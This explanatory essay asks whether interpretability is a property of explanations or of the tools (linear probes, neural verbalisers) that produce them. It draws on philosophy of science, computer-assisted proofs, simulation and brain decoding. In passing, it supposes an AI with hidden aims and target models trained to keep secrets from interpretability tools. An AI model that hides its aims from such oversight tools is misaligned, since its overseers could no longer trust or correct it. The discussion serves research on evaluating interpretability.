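# Is interpretability a property of the explanation or of the tool that produced it?

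## What is the question, and what positions are there?

Interpretability is the part of AI research in which people try to explain, in terms a person can understand, what neural networks do and how they do it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, the last of which gives an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The constants in this arithmetic, billions of them in a large language model, are set by an automatic training procedure that adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Because no person chose these constants, researchers can inspect every number in a network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

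The target model is the network that researchers want to explain. While it processes a text, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and each position. People cannot make sense of activations by looking at them, so they use tools. A tool is any procedure that takes in the target model or its activations and produces an explanation. An explanation is what a person then reads, whether a label, a score, a diagram or a text.

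Many recent tools are themselves neural networks, which has led to disagreement about what interpretability requires. Some people think an explanation only has to be understandable and true. Others think people must also understand the tool, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the explanation came from the target model or from the tool.

### One activation, two tools

Suppose a language model is processing the sentence *Le train pour Lyon part à huit heures* ("The train for Lyon leaves at eight"), and a researcher records the model's activation at the last word, halfway through the layers. This activation, *h*, is a list of 4,096 numbers.

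The researcher first gives *h* to a linear probe. A probe is a classifier that someone has trained to predict a property from activations. Here the property is whether the text is in French, and the training material is activations from a few thousand sentences whose language the researcher already knows. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of *h* (call the list of weights *w*) and one extra constant *b*. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds everything up, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

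score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

For this activation the total *w*·*h* + *b* comes to 3.48, and the output is "French: 0.97".

Then the researcher gives the same *h* to a verbaliser, a language model that takes activations as input and describes them in words. It returns a paragraph: the text is in French, the register is neutral, the subject is a railway timetable, and a platform number will probably come up next.

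If the paragraph is true, it contains much more information than the score. But anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat the computation behind the score and see what each entry of *h* contributed. Nobody can do this for the paragraph, because it came from billions of multiplications in a network that people understand no better than they understand the target model.

### Three properties under one word

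People use "interpretable" to mean different things. An explanation is legible if a person can understand it, and faithful if it is true of what the target model represents or does. A tool is transparent if a person can follow its steps from input to output. So legibility is a property of the explanation, faithfulness is a relation between the explanation and the target model, and transparency is a property of the tool.

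Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose the activation carries no information about trains, and the verbaliser mentioned a timetable because timetables are common in the French texts in its training data. The claim about the timetable is then legible, but neither of the other two holds. It is a confabulation, a specific false claim that the tool added.

Suppose the second tool returns a string of symbols that look meaningless, but from which a third network can recover exactly what the activation represents. The string is faithful to the target model, but nobody can read it or follow how the tool produced it.

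Transparency alone is easy to achieve. Suppose the linear probe's labels were shuffled before training, so that they had no connection with the sentences, and the list of label names were thrown away. Anybody could still check the weighted sum that produced "Class 17: 0.97", but that output would be neither readable nor true of anything in the target model.

Faithfulness needs more care than the other two, because "true of the target model" can mean several things. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property, such as a text being in French. First, the activation must carry information about whether the text is French, so that a probe can detect it. Second, the target model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse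 at tasks that depend on it. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the text, so that patching the information into the activation for an English sentence makes the model more likely to treat the sentence as French.

A good probe score is evidence only for the first condition. An output of "French: 0.97" can correctly indicate that the language is readable from the target model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. With a nonlinear probe, even the first condition is in doubt, because a flexible enough probe may compute the property itself.

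### The output-only view, the transparent-tool view and a position between them

On the output-only view, people should judge a tool only by its explanations. The verbaliser succeeds if its paragraph is legible and faithful.

The quickest argument for this is a regress. Suppose someone must explain the verbaliser before its paragraph counts as an explanation. The verbaliser is a large neural network, so explaining it takes another tool, and if that tool is also a large network, someone must explain it too. Either the chain never ends and no explanation ever counts, or it ends at a tool that people accept without explaining it. But if they can accept that tool without explaining it, they could have accepted the verbaliser in the same way.

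Human explainers raise the same problem. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) points out that people are not transparent either, since the processes by which they make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them. A researcher who studies a network by hand and writes a paragraph about it is opaque in this sense, but nobody discards the paragraph for that reason.

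People on the other side can avoid the regress, though, by asking for a tool whose steps a person can follow, such as the linear probe. They then need no further tool to explain it. The regress argument works only against someone who wants to use an opaque tool and have it explained first.

The output-only side also argues that tools exist to do what people cannot, which is harder to answer. If the target model's computation is too complicated for a person to follow, allowing only tools that a person can follow may leave the complicated parts permanently unexplained.

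On the transparent-tool view, an explanation counts only if the tool behind it is transparent. One reason is that with an opaque tool nobody can tell whose content they are reading. The verbaliser's own training covered French and trains at length, and it could have produced the timetable without any help from *h*. (Whose knowledge a verbaliser reports is a question for experiments, and people have run some.)

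The other reason is that nobody can tell when an opaque tool will fail. With the probe, researchers can partly calculate this. If the activation changes from *h* to *h* + *d*, the total changes by exactly *w*·*d*. A researcher can work out which changes raise the score, including changes that have nothing to do with French, and can check whether Catalan sentences produce them. The verbaliser allows no comparable calculation, so people have to try it on a new kind of activation to find out how it behaves.

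The second of the two reasons seems more secure. We can know the probe's arithmetic without knowing what its weights *w* detect inside the target model. They could be detecting French, accented letters, or a topic that happened to be common in the French training sentences.

Between these views lies a third: an opaque tool is acceptable if independent checks validate it, meaning checks that do not rely on the tool's own word. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, mention an arrangement of this kind. Critical applications would get models that people can understand by design, and explanations of opaque models would serve where someone can verify the result, as in drug discovery, where an explanation suggests a hypothesis and a laboratory tests it. (They are not content with either approach, and go on to look for new ones.)

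In principle the intermediate position is close to the output-only view, which also requires that explanations be true. But on the intermediate position, a paragraph from a verbaliser does not count until the verbaliser has been checked, even if the paragraph happens to be right. It then matters a good deal whether the results of a check generalise, because researchers can test a verbaliser on activations where they already know the answer but want to use it on activations where they do not.

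It also depends on people having checks to run, and many do not have any. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. They found that 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but specialists report a similar difficulty. A thesis from November, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

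### Where the arguments come from

These arguments predate verbalisers and were first about target models. Lipton's article separated transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from a model after training. It described three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how the training works, for instance by proving that it converges to a unique solution.

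The same levels apply to tools, and even the linear probe, the standard example of a transparent tool, meets them only partly. Lipton counts its kind of training as algorithmically transparent, and a person can step through the probe's 4,096 multiplications, though slowly. But decomposability requires each input to be meaningful on its own, and the 812th entry of an activation means nothing to anyone.

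Lipton also describes an early relative of the verbaliser. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and a second to turn the first model's internal state into verbal explanations of its strategy. They trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, which rewarded it for sounding like a player whether or not what it said was true of the first model. Lipton warns that such explanations may be plausible but unfaithful.

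In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) goes further, arguing that for decisions such as bail and parole, people should stop explaining opaque models and instead build models whose form makes them understandable from the start. Rudin criticizes explanation in its usual sense, a second model that imitates the original. The imitation cannot be perfect, or people could discard the original and keep the explanation. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users cannot know which case they are in. When something goes wrong, people have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

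The last point applies directly to neural networks that explain neural networks. The point about perfect imitation applies less well, because it assumes that the explanation replaces the whole model. An explanation such as "French: 0.97" describes one property of one activation, and it can be entirely correct without replacing any part of the model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the linear model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not. If Rudin is right, this is a clear case of an explanation's content coming from the tool, even though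 linear models are among the most transparent tools. That transparency helped critics see which variable the model depended on, but it did not prevent the mistake.

Rudin's remedy, using models that are understandable by design, is not currently available for large language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer such models where feasible, but they write that many modern models have no known understandable version and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. The demand for transparency has therefore moved to the tool, since nobody knows how to make the target model transparent but researchers can at least choose which tools they use.

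The concern with faithfulness owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Plausibility is not quite the same as legibility, since a person can understand an explanation without believing it. The worst case they consider is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that prediction.

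They also show that usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness. A system could highlight parts of a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

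Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve people judging an explanation's quality, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". So someone who holds the output-only view cannot judge a tool by whether its outputs sound right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not as a property of the explanation. That seems apt for verbalisers, since developers may well prefer the ones whose paragraphs people like.

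Jacovi and Goldberg are just as critical of the other side, writing that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a step in many language models that takes a weighted sum over positions in the text. Many researchers took the weights to show which words mattered. Madsen and colleagues explain that the sum is easy to follow, but in the classic models the values it adds up come from an opaque network that may already have mixed the words together. A large weight on the fifth position therefore need not be a large weight on the fifth word. A linear probe similarly takes its input from an opaque network.

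Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful explanation, because any explanation is an approximation that loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They want degrees of faithfulness to be measured for particular tasks or regions of the input, so that people can say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Accounts that attach interpretability to explanations

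Writers disagree about what "interpretable" describes. A survey of brain imaging research, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, calls interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, the extent to which the model makes sense to people. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defines it as a property of an explanation, "not of a system or its operations". Neither definition treats interpretability as a property of the tool that produces the explanation.

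Zerilli is more permissive than the output-only view. Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision was justified from an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires, provided that it lets them track the system's behaviour. The explanation need not be faithful to how the system computes. That may be enough for someone challenging a loan refusal, but not for a researcher who wants to know what is in *h*.

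*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) starts from the claim that neural networks are already explainable. Its example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. The classification can be deduced from the input values, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Under a standard account in the philosophy of science, that deduction is an explanation, and a bigger network only makes it longer. Complexity does reduce understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. On this view, interpretation is something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one.

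This account attaches interpretability to explanations, but it doesn't fit neatly under the output-only view. It warns against ruling out complex and nonlinear models at the outset, but only because it rejects the presumption that people can understand only simple models. It doesn't thereby permit tools that nobody understands. The definition also requires more than a good output, because an interpretation must show how the new explanation relates to the old one. The new explanation might approximate the old one, cover only some of its cases, or restate it in a more familiar form.

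The verbaliser's paragraph comes with no such relation to the arithmetic it is supposed to make understandable. Someone would have to establish one, perhaps by measurement, since Erasmus and colleagues are willing to compare two models by how much their outputs differ. That puts them nearer to the intermediate position. They also acknowledge the drawbacks of approximation. Researchers have distilled neural networks into decision trees, which look readable, but the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large.

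Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which researchers try to recover the steps of a network's computation. They hold that a valid explanation in this branch concerns the model and not the software around it, refers to real entities inside the model, gives a causal chain without gaps, and makes claims that a test could refute. These are all conditions on the explanation. Faithfulness, as they define it, is also a property of the explanation. The explanation predicts values *s*ᵢ for each layer *i* of the target model, and it is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that *s*ᵢ matches the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ at every layer. Matching only the model's final output is not enough.

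*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), their second paper, starts from a case in which two teams analysed the same task and produced explanations of the same model that appeared valid but described contradictory mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, they propose a set of explanatory virtues, most of them with formulas. The accuracy of an explanation *E* is the probability it assigns to the data its makers had, P(*x*_T | *E*). Its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they had not seen, P(*x*_I | *E*). *E* is hard to vary if no small edit improves its log-accuracy minus its complexity.

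The formulas have terms for the explanation *E*, the data and, in places, the background theory, but none for where *E* came from. They are about as close as the literature comes to stating the output-only view mathematically. A footnote in the first paper also supports this view: once someone has found a good explanation, "by whatever means", other people should be able to understand it.

Yet the first paper also offers some support for the transparent-tool side. One of its examples is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Anyone who uses it assumes that the target model's features are sparse and combine linearly, and the resulting explanations depend on that assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that every tool relies on theoretical assumptions of this kind, so they do not count this as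 a defect. But a reader who does not know what a tool assumes cannot tell which parts of its output are findings. Readers therefore have a reason to know the tool's assumptions, though this demands less than being able to follow all its steps.

They are also wary of trust that rests only on a track record. In their example, an AI recommends a stock, and a sensible investor wants reasons that concern the business, not just evidence that earlier tips paid off, especially if the AI might have aims of its own. If the only ground for believing a verbaliser's paragraph is that earlier paragraphs were right, its reader is like an investor who knows only that earlier tips paid off.

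Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a test for explanations that does not depend on their source. If an explanation predicts the activations well at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the truth. They concede that the statistical thresholds researchers use may be much too lax to support this conclusion. The test also applies only to explanations that make layer-by-layer predictions, and neither "French: 0.97" nor the paragraph about the railway timetable makes any.

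## How do other sciences judge instruments that nobody fully understands?

Scientists relied on instruments they did not understand long before anyone built a verbaliser. Biologists used microscopes for about two centuries with a mistaken idea of how the image forms, and since 1976 mathematicians have accepted a theorem whose original proof no person could check in full. Philosophers have argued about these cases for decades, and their arguments raise problems for both the output-only view and the transparent-tool view.

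### Microscopes

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking asks why biologists believe what a microscope shows them. He thinks the history is evidence against the view that they trust the pictures because a theory of optics implies the pictures are true. Until Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that the image comes from recombining diffracted light, people assumed that ordinary refraction alone produced it, yet they were right about much of what they saw. Users of the field emission microscope first took its pictures of large molecules to be a kind of shadow. Physicists later decided that the pictures were diffraction effects, but people went on treating them as correct.

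Hacking's main example of what produces trust in an instrument comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Under a low-powered electron microscope, small dots called dense bodies appear in blood platelets. They could have been real parts of the cell or artefacts of the microscope. To find out, researchers fixed slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then prepared the most distinctive slices for fluorescence microscopy and photographed them again. Using the letters, they matched photographs of the same part of a cell and found the dots in the same places in both. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that dense bodies were artefacts, but gave up that idea within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures.

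Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing in common physically, so it would be a very unlikely coincidence if both kept producing the same false dots in the same places. This argument that the dots are real doesn't depend on knowing what dense bodies are, and a technician can follow it without knowing much about either instrument.

Biologists also manipulate what they see under the microscope. They watch a glass needle push through a cell wall and release fluid as they turn a screw on the bench. They also look at objects whose structure they already know, such as the lettered grid. Its makers draw the grid large in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Every kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. Hacking writes that "one needs theory to make a microscope" but not to use one.

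Much of this also applies to neural networks, which helps the output-only view. Researchers can compare a verbaliser with a linear probe, alter an activation to see whether the verbaliser's paragraph changes, or train a fact into a model to see whether the tool reports it. But these checks draw on knowledge of the instrument, even when the person using it lacks that knowledge.

Agreement between instruments is strong evidence only if they go wrong independently. Suppose a verbaliser mentions a timetable 90% of the time when the activation carries that information and 10% of the time when it does not. If two verbalisers make mistakes independently, they are 0.9² / 0.1² = 81 times as likely to both mention a timetable when the information is there as when it isn't. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers built both from the same language model, the second adds nothing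 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Skaer could assume that the two microscopes were independent because physicists knew how each of them worked. Researchers can measure how often two verbalisers err together on activations whose content is already known, but not on the activations researchers want explained.

The grid comparison has a similar difficulty. It is reasonable to trust a microscope on cells after testing it on a grid, because the same laws of optics apply to metal lines and membranes. We have no such assurance for a trained network, which may be accurate on planted facts but fail on other kinds of content.

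Hacking also doesn't think that instruments deserve trust from the start. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in the laboratory, and Hacking finds this perfectly sensible, because the lenses of the time mainly showed their own defects. As late as the 1860s people still argued over globules that turned out to be artefacts. By 1983 biologists had got rid of most artefacts or learned to ignore them. Understanding the optics helped, though Hacking gives it fairly little of the credit. Verbalisers are only a few years old and are probably closer to the microscopes of Bichat's time than to Skaer's.

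One of Hacking's comparisons is harder to reconcile with the output-only view. Someone looks at a digitised image of a cell, and then paints an accurate picture of the same cell on a screen. Both pictures may be true of the cell, but the person is looking at the cell only in the first case, because a chain of physical events leads from the cell to the image. By this standard, a verbaliser's paragraph has to be true and also depend on *h*. If the verbaliser would have mentioned a timetable whatever *h* was, the mention is like the painting, even if the text really is about a timetable.

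### Computer-made proofs

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed configurations, which are small arrangements of regions, and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. Each configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that a map containing it cannot be the smallest one that needs five colours. This contradiction means that no map needs five. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) reports that the list had 1,834 configurations. A computer program checked each one.

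Not all mathematicians liked the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) report Appel's recollection of an early talk at Berkeley where the audience split by age. Those over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe a proof that contained 700 pages of hand calculations.

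In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, can be written out in a formal language, and is surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can read through it and check it. The new proof was not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians had only good reasons to believe the calculations were correct, and those reasons included facts about hardware and software. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem known through something like an experiment, and that mathematics was now open to the same kinds of error as experiments.

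Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused the proof with the checking of the proof. In his view, a hard proof by a good mathematician is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a reader cannot follow it, and so is a computer's proof that uses ordinary methods. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that trust in calculation is partly empirical, but thought this had always been so, whether people or machines did the calculating. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on experience, but added that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

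Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" too loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking it step by step. This distinction seems crucial. Appel and Haken could not check every step, but they understood why the theorem followed if every configuration was reducible, and they knew what the program did with each one. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that such a program does the mathematicians' own reasoning for them, and that they may rely on it as people rely on memory during a long proof.

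Burge's reply works only if people understand the program. If Appel and Haken had trained a neural network to recognise reducible configurations, and it had classified all 1,834 as reducible, they would have had perhaps very strong evidence for the theorem, but no proof. So the original case favours the transparent-tool view.

Since then, mathematicians have learned to separate finding a proof from checking it. In 2005 the four-colour theorem got a formal proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its kernel, the part that applies the rules, is small enough for specialists to read. For Lean, a newer proof assistant, several people have written independent checkers that can do the kernel's job, so mathematicians can also have the kind of agreement between instruments that convinced Skaer.

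The separation matters most when a neural network finds the proof. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis found by one of its models. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(δ*n*) steps. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the news two days later in *Computational Complexity*, a blog on theoretical computer science. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

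Nobody can follow the computation that produced the model's proof, but nobody needs to follow it to know that the hypothesis is false. If the kernel checks a proof and accepts it, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or random guessing. The model can be opaque because the kernel is a small program that people understand, so the demand for transparency now applies to the kernel instead.

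People still have to do some of the checking. Lean can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its readers think it means. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for a weaker bound that is still subexponential. Szeider also calculated that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, the algorithm is an exhaustive search. So the hypothesis is false, but the algorithm that refutes it will never save time on a real computer, which a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might not have expected.

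A checked proof may not show why a theorem is true. Cook says that everyone is satisfied that the four-colour theorem is true, but that nobody has yet found a proof that shows people why four colours are enough.

An opaque finder is more of a problem without a formal checker. Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue that proofs written by language models are harder to check than proofs written by people, so human checking cannot supply a justification that was missing in the first place. They call this the "reverse centaur" argument, and ask whether automatic translation into a formal language could provide a safety net. Their argument is worrying for verbalisers because the paragraphs they write are just as fluent when they are wrong.

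Interpretability has little that works like the kernel. A formal proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas the evidence for a claim about *h* is in the target model, and no agreed rules determine when a list of 4,096 numbers is about a railway timetable. A few explanations are precise enough to prove, such as a guaranteed bound on a network's output. For the rest, researchers can intervene on the target model or predict its behaviour. They understand how those checks work, though the checks are far from conclusive. They can also ask another language model to grade the paragraph, but that puts an opaque tool in the one place where the mathematical arrangement requires a tool that people understand.

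### Simulations and idealised models

Most sciences have no kernel either. A climate model takes far more steps than anyone could follow, and nobody can yet check its projections for 2100 against the actual climate. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that matters for justifying its results. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those things.

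On this definition, Appel and Haken's computation and a verbaliser are both opaque. The important difference is that Appel and Haken wrote the rules for their computation, even though they could not follow the run. People can't follow a verbaliser's run either, and they don't know its rules beyond the arithmetic.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), argue that people can trust a simulation even if it is opaque. They rely on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this view, a person can be justified in believing a simulation's result without being able to follow all of its steps, as long as the simulation is in fact reliable. They describe four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and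 comparing its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which means varying the model to see which results still hold. The other two are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

Computational reliabilism is the best philosophical support for accepting an opaque tool after independent checks, but a verbaliser cannot meet all of its criteria. A verbaliser can have a track record, but nobody wrote down equations for it to solve, so there is nothing to verify in the usual sense, and experts know little about how it works.

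A track record is evidence only about cases like the ones already tested. If a verbaliser makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen activations, people can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a mistake, that limit is about 1%. The calculation assumes that later activations come from the same source as the test activations, which is doubtful once researchers move from activations where they know the right answer to ones where they don't.

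Philosophers call a version of this the generality problem for reliabilism. Any process belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. A verbaliser might be right 95% of the time about activations in general and 40% of the time about activations from models that developers have trained to keep a secret. To decide which figure applies to a particular paragraph of its output, we need some idea of what the tool responds to, and its track record alone doesn't provide that. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can argue that a model tested on last year's storms should work for this year's because the same laws of fluid flow govern both.

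Another defence of imperfect tools drops the requirement that explanations be accurate in every respect. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds to the "rationalisation objection", which is related to Rudin's complaint about imitations. The objection is that if an explanation comes from a second model that works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, the explanation probably gives people no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that such models work differently from the original and sometimes disagree with it, but denies that this stops them from giving understanding.

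Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method for explaining a single decision by a classifier. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different parts greyed out and collects the network's answer for each. It fits a linear model to those answers, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and displays the parts of the photograph with the most influence in that model. Researchers used LIME to find that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

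The network itself is not linear, so LIME misrepresents it. Fleisher compares this with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. A more accurate equation, due to van der Waals, corrects for both:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

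Setting *a* and *b* to zero in the van der Waals equation gives the ideal gas law. Neither value is zero for any real gas, but treating them as zero makes the law easier to use and shows that attraction and molecular size hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Fleisher thinks LIME does the same when it greys out a region of an image. The region had some influence on the network, but LIME sets that influence to zero to mark the region as unimportant.

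Fleisher concedes that plain mistakes can also make a model simpler, so simplicity is evidence of a good idealisation only in a model that also predicts well. An idealisation also differs from a mistake in that its users know something about how it departs from the truth. Physicists know where the gas law is wrong and roughly by how much. LIME's users at least know that it always fits a linear model, so they know what kind of error to expect. But a grey region remains ambiguous, because it may not have mattered or may have mattered in a way that a linear model cannot capture.

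Nobody chose a verbaliser's falsehoods or can list them. A reader who reaches the railway timetable cannot tell whether it is a harmless simplification or a confabulation. Fleisher's argument therefore defends simple, transparent tools even when they are somewhat unfaithful, but it is a much weaker defence of opaque ones.

### Brain decoding

For more than twenty years, neuroscientists have faced almost the same problem as interpretability researchers. They record a person's brain activity in a scanner while the person looks at pictures, then train a classifier to predict from the activity what the person was looking at. The brain takes the place of the target model, and the classifier is a probe. The usual method, functional MRI, measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, cubes of tissue a few millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

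In an early success, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used linear classifiers in 2005 to read the orientation of striped patterns from activity in the visual cortex. The result was surprising because neurons that prefer one orientation sit together in columns much narrower than a voxel, and it led to a long dispute over what the classifiers were detecting. Some researchers thought they were picking up slight imbalances between columns within each voxel. Others thought they were using a much coarser map of orientation preferences spread across the cortex. Anyone could inspect the classifiers' weights, but that did not settle the dispute.

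In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticise the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if people can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier exploits any difference that helps it, including differences that the brain never uses. Making the classifier linear does not solve this problem. Defenders of the dictum point out that a neuron could compute a similar weighted sum of its inputs, which shows that the brain could read the information in this way but not that it does.

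Ritchie and colleagues suggest checking whether the classifier predicts behaviour. For a linear classifier, the distance of an activity pattern *h* from the boundary between two categories is |*w*·*h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖, which is the size of the total in the French example divided by the length of *w*. If people categorise pictures faster when the activity patterns lie further from the boundary, the brain is more likely to be using the information the classifier found. A good decoding score does not provide this evidence.

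In *Beyond linear regression*, Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2022) argue that whether a mapping should be linear depends on what researchers want to know. A linear mapping makes sense for testing whether another brain area could read out some information with a weighted sum, though it is not automatically realistic, since no neuron has access to every voxel in the brain. A nonlinear mapping may be better for testing whether the information is present at all. A linear mapping can also be hard to interpret, because it may have thousands of features that mean nothing to anyone. The paper recommends measuring how complex a mapping is instead of classifying it as linear or nonlinear. This suggests asking how much an interpretability tool could compute by itself, which is a different question from whether a person can follow the tool.

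The closest parallel to a verbaliser is a newer kind of decoder that produces pictures. A regression first uses the brain activity to predict a list of numbers describing what the person saw, including features that a language network derives from captions. A diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images from descriptions, then turns those numbers into a picture. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto published a method of this kind in 2023, as did Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen. Some of the pictures look like photographs of what the person was seeing.

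Shirakawa, Kamitani and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested how far this success extends. The methods' developers had used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Shirakawa and colleagues applied the methods to a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose designers chose test pictures from categories absent from the training pictures. The methods performed markedly worse. An older method that does not use text features held up on both datasets, so the drop was not simply due to worse brain recordings in Deeprecon.

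They traced part of the problem to the pictures in the Natural Scenes Dataset. In a plot of the text features, the pictures formed a limited number of clusters, and test pictures fell into the same clusters as training pictures. A method could therefore do well by identifying a picture's cluster and letting the diffusion model generate the rest.

Scores can hide this. A common test is whether a reconstruction is closer to the true picture than to another picture chosen at random. Suppose a method gets only the category right, and there are *k* equally common categories. It passes whenever the other picture comes from a different category, and half the time when both come from the same one, so its score is 1 − 1/(2*k*), or 95% with ten categories.

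Shirakawa and colleagues also showed mathematically why clustered training data limits the first stage. The basic reason is visible in the formula for ridge regression, a standard linear method. Let *X* hold the training brain patterns, one per row, and *Y* the features of the corresponding pictures. For a new brain pattern *x*, the predicted features are

*ŷ* = *x*(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

where λ is a constant that keeps the weights small and *I* is the identity matrix. Everything to the left of *Y* works out to a list of numbers, one for each training picture. So *ŷ* is always a weighted sum of the training features, whatever the person is looking at. If the training features lie close to a few cluster centres, every prediction lies close to a combination of those centres. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". In their simulations, more diverse training data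 made the methods generalise better, but they also found that text features alone do not contain enough to recover what a picture looked like.

They conclude that the photographic reconstructions may be largely a mixture of classification into familiar categories and invention by the diffusion model. This is the same problem as Hacking's painted cell, except that the invented details often match the image the person saw. The diffusion model produces a sharp picture even when the brain data contain too little information, whereas a weaker generator would have produced a blur and people would have noticed the problem.

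Testing on unfamiliar categories exposed the failure without anyone having to understand the diffusion model, as one would expect on the output-only view. But to explain the failure, Shirakawa and colleagues relied on the first stage being linear, which let them show that this stage cannot get far from its training clusters. Nobody knows how to give a comparable argument for a large nonlinear network.

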